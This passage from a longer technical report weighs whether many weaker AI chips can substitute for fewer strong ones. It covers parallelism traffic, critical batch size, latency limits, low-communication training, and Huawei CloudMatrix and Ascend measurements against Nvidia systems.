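| Data | 2P(n − 1) | 1.6 trillion |
| Expert | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n | 8 trillion |
| Tensor | 4bLd(n − 1) | 130 trillion |

Tensor parallelism moves about 80 times as much data as data parallelism does, so developers try to keep it inside scale-up systems such as Nvidia's NVL72, where the links are fastest. Large clusters combine tensor, data and pipeline parallelism. To minimise total traffic in a cluster with 16 times as many chips, a developer would split the matrices into four times as many pieces and use twice as many model copies and twice as many pipeline stages.

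### Critical batch size

Data and pipeline parallelism both split up the batch, so a larger batch can keep more chips busy. But the gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training data, and once that estimate is precise enough, adding more tokens to the batch helps little. The critical batch size is the batch size at which these diminishing returns set in.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, a study from the chipmaker Cerebras, use a formula for the cost of large batches that goes back to work at OpenAI in 2018:

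tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given quality. At three times that size, it needs four times the minimum, and the number of steps falls by only a third. A developer with spare chips can make this trade, but it saves little time for the extra computing.

### Where utilization starts to fall

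Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied how large a training run can get if it must finish in three months. An experiment would take millions of GPUs, so they wrote a simulator that tries the possible combinations of the four methods and picks the fastest. It simplifies a model to a stack of matrix multiplications. The simulated runs use 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a given amount of compute. The critical batch size grows slowly, with the sixth root of the run's compute.

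A larger run needs more chips to finish on time, but its matrices and batches grow more slowly than the total computation, so each chip gets a smaller block of work. Arithmetic scales with a block's volume and data movement with its surface area, so moving data takes a larger share of the time as blocks shrink. When an H100 multiplies 8-bit matrices smaller than about 900 by 900, memory bandwidth limits its speed.

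The table shows the run size at which utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

| GPU | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |

A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would occupy about 6.5 million H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. These limits are optimistic in that the simulated chips never fail. They are also sensitive to the assumptions. In the paper's simplified formula, the limit varies with the square of the batch size, so a threefold error in batch size changes the limit ninefold.

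In October 2024 the largest training run used about 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the compute used in frontier runs grew four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024. If that pace has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Leading developers seldom publish the figure, but known hardware gives a rough check. Colossus as it stood in March 2025 could do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. The largest runs therefore probably still use no more than a tenth of the H100's limit. Nvidia's newer systems should raise the limit further because they tightly link 72 GPUs, compared with eight in the simulated H100 nodes.

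### The latency wall

When a run is short of bandwidth, a developer can still speed it up by adding chips and links, though at lower utilization. But extra chips do not shorten latency, the fixed delay before even the smallest message arrives or the smallest multiplication finishes.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum time of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and assumed 9 microseconds with network delay included. This minimum hardly matters yet, because by their estimate a single multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, took about a millisecond. But a larger model needs more tokens, and if the batch cannot grow to match, the run must fit more steps into the same three months, which leaves less time for each.

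The time per step and the batch size limit how large a training run can be. If each step takes 0.1 seconds, a 90-day run has time for 7.8 × 10^7 steps. At 4 million tokens per step, it processes 3.1 × 10^14 tokens, enough for a model of 1.6 × 10^13 parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Doubling the batch size doubles both the number of tokens and the size of the model they can train, so the compute limit quadruples. Halving the time per step has the same effect.

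The shortest possible step depends on the number of layers. In the paper's standard case, the model has 100 blocks with two multiplications each, and a step passes through them forwards and backwards. That makes 400 operations in sequence, which take 3.6 milliseconds at 9 microseconds each. This is 28 times shorter than the step in the example, so the limit rises about 770-fold, to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Beyond this limit, called the latency wall, no number of chips can finish the run in three months. Latency starts to reduce utilization at a smaller scale, about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

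Both limits are proportional to the square of the ratio of batch size to number of blocks. Using half as many blocks, each twice as large, would therefore raise the limits fourfold without changing the number of parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much quality such a wide, shallow model would lose. Hardware improvements help most when combined. In the simulations, cutting latency tenfold raises the H100's limit from 2 × 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP, and linking every GPU at the speed of Nvidia's fastest connections raises it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10^31. Developers would probably run out of money before reaching that limit, because a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

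### Three times as many chips, each a third as fast

The same theory gives a fairly exact answer to what happens when a developer replaces each strong chip with three weak ones. Take the multiplication of an I × K matrix by a K × J matrix, and split the three dimensions into n_I, n_K and n_J parts across n = n_I × n_K × n_J chips. Counting the forward and backward passes, the chips must exchange

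traffic = 2 × [IJ(n_K − 1) + KJ(n_I − 1) + IK(n_J − 1)]

For a fixed n this is smallest when each chip's block of work is a cube. With many chips it then comes to about

traffic ≈ 6 × (IJK)^(2/3) × n^(1/3)

Using three times as many chips therefore raises total traffic by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44. That traffic is divided among all the chips, so each handles 1.44/3, or 48%, of what a strong chip handled. The paper's formula for traffic between a chip and its own memory scales the same way.

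A weak chip with a third of the arithmetic speed thus needs only about half the network and memory bandwidth of a strong one to keep pace. If its links are also only a third as fast, communication takes 44% longer, which slows training once there is too little computation to overlap with it. Pipeline parallelism adds a fourth dimension along which to split the work, which would reduce the penalty to about 32%.

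The A100 closely matches the chip in this example. It has about a third of the H100's FP16 speed, and in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations it had half the network bandwidth and nearly half the memory bandwidth. Its limit for dense models was slightly higher than the H100's, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP against 2 × 10^28, although doing the same work would take about three times as many A100s.

This supports Huang's argument about parallelism, on the condition that the weaker chips have good memory and links. The condition is strict. In the paper's simplified formula, the run size at which bandwidth starts to hurt is proportional to

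(network bandwidth)^4 × (memory bandwidth)^2 / (arithmetic speed)^4

A chip with a third of the H100's arithmetic speed and the same bandwidth would raise the limit on run size 81-fold, to just below the point where latency becomes the constraint. A chip with a third of the H100's performance in every respect would lower the limit to a ninth of the H100's, or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is roughly the size of the largest runs today. Patel suggests that older HBM might be slower by almost an order of magnitude. If so, that would be a more serious objection than the slower arithmetic.

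Latency puts a larger cluster of slower chips at a disadvantage, because messages in a larger cluster often pass through more switches and take longer to arrive. The paper's latency formula omits this effect by assuming that the delay is the same for any number of chips. Under that assumption, chip speed does not affect the limit. A chip that is a third as fast takes the same time to do a third of the work, so a fixed delay takes up the same share of both chips' time. But the size of the largest possible run falls with the square of the delay, so if the delay grows by half, the limit falls by more than half.

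Hardware failures also limit how many chips can share one run. If every chip is equally reliable, a run with three times as many chips has failures three times as often, and in ordinary training one failure stops the whole run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) simulated this effect in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, assuming that each chip fails once a year. A run that could continue on the surviving chips after a short reconfiguration did useful work 88% of the time with 150,000 chips, 69% with 600,000 and 40% with 2.4 million. Without that ability, a run with 150,000 chips did useful work 72% of the time. The next section covers measured failure rates.

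### Later estimates of the critical batch size

Batch size strongly affects the limits, so the weakest part of the 2024 analysis is its assumption that the critical batch size grows with only the sixth root of the amount of computing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived this rate from theory and an older experiment. They also tried a much faster rate from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with an exponent of 0.33. In the full simulation, this raised the H100's limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which they considered rather optimistic.

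Bergsma and colleagues have since measured the critical batch size more directly. They trained hundreds of small models at different batch sizes and found that it grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found almost the same exponent, 0.47, with a different training method. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so the critical batch size grows with about the fourth root of compute. That lies between the two assumptions in the 2024 paper. Under that paper's simplified formula, the point where utilization falls would rise by a factor of roughly 10 to 30.

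The DeepSeek figure is probably too high for this purpose. DeepSeek fitted it to the batch size that gives the best result for a given amount of compute, which is smaller than the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues also found that fitting batch size to compute in this way works only while the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed.

The latency limit depends on the absolute size of the critical batch as well as how fast it grows. For the 3 × 10^28 FLOP example, the formula from Zhang and colleagues would give a critical batch size of about 150 million tokens, rather than the 4 million assumed. If that were right, the latency limit would be over a thousand times higher. But Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to a model with 302 million parameters, and the model in the example is about 50,000 times larger. The formula is therefore stronger evidence that 4 million is conservative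 than it is for any specific larger value.

Developers can also change the batch size during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size at successive points in training and found that it rises. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model with small batches at first and larger ones later, and it reached slightly better quality than the original version in 43% fewer steps.

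Better optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the parameters, may help too. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the newer Muon with AdamW, the usual choice, on a sparse model with 30 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. Muon reached a lower loss (prediction error) at two and three times the normal batch size than AdamW did at the normal size. If the batch can be tripled without making training less efficient, the latency wall moves up ninefold. However, the larger-batch runs started with smaller batches and the AdamW baseline did not, which may explain part of the benefit. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) warns that in such comparisons researchers often estimate the critical batch size from a bend in a graph, which can be misleading on its own.

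Large batches have shown little penalty in tests at modest sizes. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), increasing the batch from 256,000 tokens to 2 million raised the loss of a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens by at most 0.004. Still, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out, the largest batch a cluster can handle is not always the best choice, because beyond the critical batch size extra chips mostly add redundant information.

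A developer with many chips could also train a smaller model on more text. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that this can be the fastest way to reach a given quality under data parallelism, since more tokens allow a larger batch and a smaller model takes less time per step. It helps less if latency determines most of the time per step, because the run needs more steps and each takes nearly as long as it would with a larger model.

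### Training with infrequent communication

Ordinary data parallelism combines gradients at every step. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, communicates much less often. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends out the changes in its parameters. The system averages these changes and uses the result to update a shared model, from which every group continues. If the groups communicate every 100 steps, they exchange about a hundredth as much data.

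*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) predicted from smaller runs that DiLoCo would do slightly better than ordinary training in many settings, even though one would expect the copies to drift apart and make the model worse. Tests with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed this, with communication cut by a factor of more than 100. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted, however, that most such studies measured only how well the models predict text and gave little evidence about their abilities after fine-tuning.

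The original method still made every group wait for the slowest. In the 2026 version from Douillard and colleagues, a central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready and the others catch up later, so a failure stops only one group. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, splitting the run into eight groups raised useful time from 58% to 88%, the same as for a single group of 150,000 chips. Douillard and colleagues propose as a general rule that a run split into M groups loses about as much time to failures as an unsplit run with 1/M as many chips. A developer with three times as many weak chips could therefore offset the extra failures by using three times as many groups, as long as the model's quality doesn't drop.

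In tests, a model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks after training with this method on 1.2 million simulated chips with frequent failures, compared with 70.1 after ordinary training without failures. The method also worked with a mixture of two kinds of Google TPU, in which the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added further variation. That gap is much smaller than the threefold gap between an A100 and an H100. In principle, a developer could put more chips in the groups with weaker ones, so that all groups finish at about the same time.

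Distance is also becoming less of an obstacle. Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Sending one 16-bit copy of the model over such a link takes 40 to 90 seconds, and ordinary training would need a transfer of about that size at every step. Google's method finished more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization over the same kind of link.

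Splitting a training run across sites is useful for a country or company with plenty of electricity spread over many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. At Colossus's 1,500 watts per chip, 10 gigawatts would power nearly 7 million H100s, about the number at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect data movement to reduce utilization. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes such networks of data centres, each drawing about a gigawatt, from projects that pool computers over the public internet.

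The evidence comes from small runs. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 1/20,000 of what Colossus could do in 90 days. Parts of training also remain sequential when groups communicate infrequently, because each group still passes every batch through all the layers in order. More groups also mean more total tokens per step, which brings back the limit on useful batch size. The method relaxes the limits from bandwidth and failures much more than the limit from latency.

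### Inference and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to update one another several times a second during this stage. Groups of chips doing inference don't need these updates, because answering a request doesn't change the model's parameters.

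Much of reinforcement learning has the same advantage. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts, known as sampling, is inference. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes up less than a megabyte, so a distant data centre can send it back quickly. The data centre also needs the updated parameters from time to time, and sending a trillion parameters in 8-bit numbers takes about 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Adjusting the parameters still requires tightly linked chips, but a developer could do that on a small stock of strong chips and leave the sampling to a larger stock of weak ones.

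Sampling is also sequential, because a language model normally writes each token only after the one before. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes on chips that generate 50 tokens a second, and 100 minutes on chips a third as fast. Adding more groups of chips produces more attempts but doesn't finish any of them sooner. If a run needs 1,000 rounds of adjustment and each round waits for attempts of this length, the waiting alone takes 23 days on the fast chips and 69 days on the slow ones. Developers can reduce the wait by starting the next round before the longest attempts have finished, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

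## Tests on working clusters: many weaker chips against fewer strong ones

The ideal test of the claim would run the same job on a large cluster of weak chips and on a smaller cluster of strong ones with equal total speed. Most published tests are less direct. Engineers add more chips of the same kind to a cluster, compare two Nvidia generations, or measure a Huawei system and compare the result with someone else's figures for Nvidia.

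### Adding chips of one kind

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 8 to 2,048 H100 GPUs. It used a form of data parallelism in which each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest from the others as needed. Going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs cut the speed of each by 37%, because the computation per GPU stayed the same while communication took longer. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, since a waiting GPU draws almost as much power as a busy one. With 16 times as many GPUs, training therefore ran ten times as fast but drew 15 times the power, so each token took about 50% more energy.

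Most of that loss came from how the researchers had divided the work. At 2,048 GPUs, adding a little tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53% and power by only 30 watts per GPU. If this gain applies to the same runs, as the matching settings suggest, each GPU then ran at about 96% of its speed in the 128-GPU cluster.

A fixed batch size is harder to work around. With the batch held at 32 sequences, or about 130,000 tokens, utilization fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to below 15% on 256. Frontier developers use far larger batches, so their utilization would fall this far only with many more chips.

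Nvidia published a much larger test in November 2026. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan et al., 2026) ran a sparse model with 2 trillion parameters on up to 12,288 GB300s, in groups of 72 connected by fast links. The table compares these results with the H100 tests and with *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which trained Portuguese language models on A100s.

| Test | Growth of the cluster | Speed each chip kept |
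|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, growing batch | 128 to 2,048 H100s | 63% |
| The same, with tensor parallelism at 2,048 | 128 to 2,048 H100s | about 96% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, fixed batch | 16 to 256 H100s | under 38% |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | 4 to 64 nodes of A100s | 87% |
| Fan and colleagues, growing batch | 4,096 to 12,288 GB300s | 98% |
| Fan and colleagues, fixed batch | 6,144 to 12,288 GB300s | 92% |

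Nvidia's 98% means the cluster lost little speed as it grew, but the result is less impressive because each GPU was using a modest share of its peak to begin with. Each sustained 1.06 petaFLOP/s, only about 21% of its 8-bit peak if that peak equals the B200's. The largest run also processed about 100 million tokens per step. The test measured speed, not whether a model learns efficiently from batches of that size.

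Software made a large difference on identical hardware. When a cluster training a shortened version of a DeepSeek model grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, Nvidia's earlier software kept 79% of the speed per GPU, and the new software kept 98%. A developer with weaker chips needs more of them for the same job, and so depends more on software that scales this well.

### Older Nvidia chips against newer ones

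Fernandez and colleagues also compared A100s with H100s, choosing the best division of work for each. Utilization was 60% on the A100s and 41% on the H100s. The H100's memory and links improved less than its arithmetic speed, so it spends more of its time waiting for data.

At those rates an A100 sustains about 0.19 petaFLOP/s and an H100 about 0.40. One H100 therefore did the work of 2.2 A100s, compared with the 3.2 that their peak speeds imply, so counting chips in H100-equivalents by peak speed would understate the A100s' capacity by about a third. At rated power, the A100s would need 24% more electricity for the same work, rather than the 81% more implied by peak speeds. This is good evidence for the theoretical result that weak chips with relatively fast links are efficient substitutes for strong ones. The comparison slightly favors the A100, because a cluster with 2.2 times as many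 chips would lose some speed to extra communication.

More memory per chip can instead favor fewer, stronger chips. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 H100s with 32 H200s at Georgia Tech. The two clusters had similar total memory, but the H100 cluster had twice the arithmetic speed.

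The 64 H100s were faster than the 32 H200s on Llama 3 70B and the smaller of two sparse Mixtral models, where arithmetic took most of the time. The gap narrowed on the larger Mixtral and a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the H200s matched or beat the H100s when the work was divided in certain ways. In some of those cases they also used less energy per token. Because each H200 has more memory, each model fitted into fewer nodes and sent less data over the links between them. Those links ran at 100 gigabits per second, which is slow for a training cluster and would have favoured the H200s.

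### Failures and slow chips

In ordinary training, every chip waits for the slowest one. During the Georgia Tech tests, a power fault in one node made its GPUs more than four times slower and disrupted the whole run. Healthy chips also vary in speed. When Fan and colleagues profiled Nvidia's earlier software on 512 GPUs, the time lost waiting for parameters ranged from 0.39 to 0.93 seconds per step. Nearly all of that variation came from waiting for the last GPU in each group.

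Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. That works out to one interruption per chip every 5.8 years, a lower rate than the one per chip per year assumed in Google's simulations of failure-tolerant training. Meta still kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

### CloudMatrix 384 and the GB200 NVL72

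Huawei had already joined its weaker chips together, as Huang said it could. Its CloudMatrix 384 is a scale-up system of 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 ordinary processors. The chips fill 12 racks, and four more hold the switches. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 B200s in one rack and links them with copper cables. Copper carries such fast signals only a short distance, so Huawei uses optical links between its racks. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% lower than within a node, and latency is less than a microsecond higher.

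*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, is the best-known comparison of the two systems. It is based on specifications, not tests. The table combines its figures with the specifications of the individual chips. The power figures are the commonly quoted ones, and they are consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of a 4.1-fold difference.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
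|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| FP16 speed (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Speed in the shortest format (10^15 operations per second) | about 580, 8-bit | 720, 4-bit | 0.8 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Link bandwidth, one way (TB/s) | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | about 559 | 132–145 | about 4 |

The link figure for Huawei is based on Dylan Patel and colleagues' count of 14 optical transceivers per chip. Each link needs a transceiver at each end, so a chip has seven links. At 400 gigabits per second per link, that gives each chip a total of about 350 gigabytes per second each way, compared with 900 for a GPU in the NVL72.

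In FP16, Huawei's system of 384 chips is clearly faster than Nvidia's system of 72, but it uses about 2.5 times as much power per operation. Nvidia's system is faster if it can use 4-bit numbers, because Huawei's 910C supports neither FP4 nor FP8 and the shortest format it can use is 8-bit integers (INT8).

CloudMatrix 384's size may also make it harder to keep running. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar design with 256 H100s, but according to Dylan Patel and colleagues it never went into production because its optical transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. CloudMatrix 384 has 6,912 transceivers. SemiAnalysis considers software that prevents network failures one of China's strengths, but nobody can confirm that from a specification sheet.

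### Prefill and decode

Answering a request has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. The two phases put heavy load on different parts of the chip.

A parameter stored in eight bits takes up one byte, and each token that uses it needs about two operations. A chip therefore has enough arithmetic to keep busy only if it processes at least this many tokens for each reading of the parameters:

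break-even number of tokens = peak speed / (2 × memory bandwidth)

This threshold is about 300 tokens for the H100 in FP8 and about 235 for the 910C in INT8. A prompt of several thousand tokens far exceeds it, so arithmetic speed usually limits prefill. In decode, each request supplies only a token or two at a time, so the operator has to combine many requests to reach the threshold. Each request also has its own cache of results from earlier tokens, and one read of that cache can serve several requests only if they begin with the same text.

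Sparse models make this harder because each token uses only a few experts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert handles one request in 32 on average. Huawei spread one copy of the model over 160 chips, each holding 96 requests. Each expert then handles about 480 requests at a time, well above the break-even point. With the same number of requests per chip, an ordinary eight-chip node would give each expert only 24.

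Throughput per chip falls when users need faster responses. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens per second from each chip at just under 50 milliseconds per token. To get below 15 milliseconds, they had to cut the requests per chip from 96 to 8, and throughput fell to 538 tokens per second. Each expert then handled only about 40 requests, and memory bandwidth became the constraint again. Nvidia's chips face the same trade-off, so these figures do not measure a penalty specific to weak chips. They do suggest that such a penalty would be largest in fast decoding of a large model, which requires many chips to work on each token and exchange results quickly. Prefill and slow, high-volume decoding are easier to spread over weak chips.

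### Huawei's serving measurements

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H100 figures come from SGLang, an open-source serving program, and the H800 figures from DeepSeek.

| Tokens per second per chip | Prefill | Decode |
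|---|---|---|
| 910C, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both prefill and decode, although its 8-bit peak is only 76% as high. Huawei emphasises speed per unit of peak arithmetic, where its chip comes out ahead. That measure is reasonable for prefill but overstates the 910C's efficiency in decode, which depends more on memory bandwidth. The 910C's bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second is nearly equal to the H100's 3.35, and the H100 decoded slightly faster per unit of bandwidth.

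The comparison has other limits. Nobody ran the systems side by side, and the decode figures for both the 910C and the H100 assume that a shortcut for guessing the next token succeeds 70% of the time. Huawei's engineers had tuned their software for this one model. The comparison also used the H100 rather than the GB200 NVL72, the system CloudMatrix resembles. The switch to 8-bit integers seems to have done little harm, since scores on 16 benchmarks stayed within about two points of those of DeepSeek's own service.

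In early 2025, press reports credited DeepSeek with a less favourable finding, that the 910C reached 60% of an H100's speed in inference. This figure is second-hand and the details of the test are missing, so it is hard to compare with Huawei's. Replacing one H100 would take 1.7 chips by DeepSeek's figure and 1.1 by Huawei's. Better software could explain much of the difference. By either figure, Huang's "twice as many" was enough to match an H100 at inference, but Blackwell and Rubin are much faster.

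### Training on Ascend chips

Huawei has published utilization figures for its own Pangu models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model trained on 8,192 Ascend chips, with utilization of about 43% at baseline and over 50% after further system optimization. The chips had 64 gigabytes of memory each and were grouped in nodes of eight, so the result does not depend on a large scale-up system like CloudMatrix. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% utilization for a sparse model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips.

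Both figures for the dense model are at least as high as the 41% that Fernandez and colleagues measured on H100s, so several thousand Ascend chips can share one run without unusual waste, although each contributes less because its peak is lower. Pipeline stages stood idle more in larger clusters because a limited batch had to be divided among more copies of the model. The sparse model lost more speed, and much of Huawei's work on it went into reducing traffic between experts. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a smaller sparse model for which the same kind of software work raised utilization by a relative 35%. Chips with immature software may therefore have more speed left to gain than established ones.

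These are Huawei's own figures for its own models, on clusters much smaller than the 200,000-chip Colossus. The Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly trained its GLM-5 model on Ascend chips too. The chip count and utilization of that run would be stronger evidence than Huawei's figures, because Zhipu does not make the chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report from September 2026, says that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training and use more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips. One would expect this split if weak chips substitute well for strong ones in inference and less well in frontier training, though Nvidia's familiar software would encourage it too.

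### ChinaTalk's two countries

In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk responded to Huang with *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, which compares two hypothetical countries, each with 2 million H100-equivalents. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips: 300,000 Blackwells and Rubins concentrated in a few data centres, 600,000 H100s and H800s, and 650,000 older ones. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million: 50,000 frontier chips spread across several clusters, 450,000 in a middle tier, and 6.5 million older or inference-oriented chips such as the H20, a slowed-down Nvidia chip for China. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of frontier models, and that Huaweiopolis could not close the gap with more chips. Its three reasons are number format, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

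It is fair to object that analysts' counts depend on number format. Rubin equals four H100s in FP16 and nearly nine in FP8, and in FP4 it does almost 18 times as many operations as an H100 does in FP8. (ChinaTalk writes of eight and four "digits", but these formats have eight and four bits.) The 910C equals about three quarters of an H100 in both 16-bit and 8-bit work. Two stocks of chips that look equal in FP16 can therefore differ severalfold once developers move to shorter formats. Huaweiopolis thus has less computing power than the count implies, but more chips could in principle make up the shortfall.

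ChinaTalk's point about memory is weaker. It compares the bandwidth of single chips, 3.2 terabytes per second for the 910C and 8 for Blackwell. But total arithmetic speed is equal in its example, so the relevant figure is bandwidth per unit of arithmetic speed.

| TB/s of memory bandwidth per petaFLOP/s | 910C | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 8-bit | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

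At equal arithmetic speed, a stock of 910Cs has more memory bandwidth than a stock of B200s. The H20 fits ChinaTalk's argument even less well, because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H100's but gave it faster memory, at 4 terabytes per second. If only a third of the 6.5 million chips were H20s, those alone would have nearly 9 million terabytes per second of bandwidth. Nvidiana's whole stock would have about 6 million if its frontier chips were Blackwells and its older ones A100s, and about 9 million if the frontier chips were Rubins.

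That bandwidth helps a single large model only if the network lets the chips exchange results quickly. The theory of parallel training gives a rough estimate of how much bandwidth each chip needs. A B200 is 3.2 times as fast as a 910C in FP16. If 3.2 times as many 910Cs share the work, each needs about 46% of a B200's bandwidth to keep pace. The 910C has 40% of the B200's memory bandwidth and, in CloudMatrix, 39% of its link bandwidth. Moving data would therefore take about 15% to 20% longer, which is a real handicap but not a prohibitive one.

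Outside such systems, ChinaTalk's case is much stronger. Millions of chips in separate buildings cannot train one model by conventional methods, and few of Huaweiopolis's chips sit in large, tightly linked clusters. But ChinaTalk assumes part of its conclusion by specifying that only Nvidiana's frontier chips are concentrated. A country that installed its weaker chips in well-connected systems would do much better. The Pangu runs are evidence of this at several thousand chips. Neither Huawei's measurements nor ChinaTalk's argument is enough to tell whether it would hold at 100,000.

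### The Atlas SuperPoDs

Huawei is responding to its slower chips by building larger scale-up systems. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which has 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. The Atlas 960 will link up to 15,488 chips of the following generation. According to The Straits Times, Huawei's technology will soon connect as many as 100,000 chips in a cluster. In the coming quarters, the company also plans to ship optical modules that sit next to the processor, which should speed up links between chips.

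Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) sets out the planned specifications beside Nvidia's.

| | 950DT | 960DT | 960PR | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | late 2026 | early 2027 | third quarter of 2027 | 2026 |
| FP8 speed (petaFLOP/s) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 17.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 19.2 |

Huawei's 960DT, planned for 2027, should roughly match Nvidia's Hopper generation in FP8 speed and have twice the H200's memory bandwidth. The article puts it well behind the H200, but the 4 petaFLOP/s it lists for the H200 appears to be a sparse speed. The dense speed is about 2 petaFLOP/s.

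The 960DT has a ninth of Rubin's arithmetic speed but half its memory bandwidth, which makes it much better suited to decode than to prefill. The 960PR has a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth and is meant for prefill, where slower and presumably cheaper memory limits performance less. Huawei is designing different chips for the two phases to avoid using scarce fast memory on work that doesn't require it.

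A full Atlas 960 SuperPoD would reach about 30 exaFLOP/s in FP8 (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s). About 1,700 Rubins, or 24 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, have the same peak speed. Huawei would connect all its chips as one system, while traffic between Nvidia's racks would use a slower network. But the number of Huawei chips needed to match one Nvidia chip is growing. In 8-bit work, one B200 equals about three 910Cs, and one Rubin will equal almost nine 960DTs. Even the Ascend 980, planned for 2029, would have less than half of Rubin's FP8 speed. Dwarkesh Patel worried that the required multiple would keep rising, and under Huawei's own plans it does, at least for arithmetic. These figures are announced specifications, and no one has yet published a measurement of the utilization that 15,000 linked Ascend chips can sustain.

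### LineShine and the Linpack test

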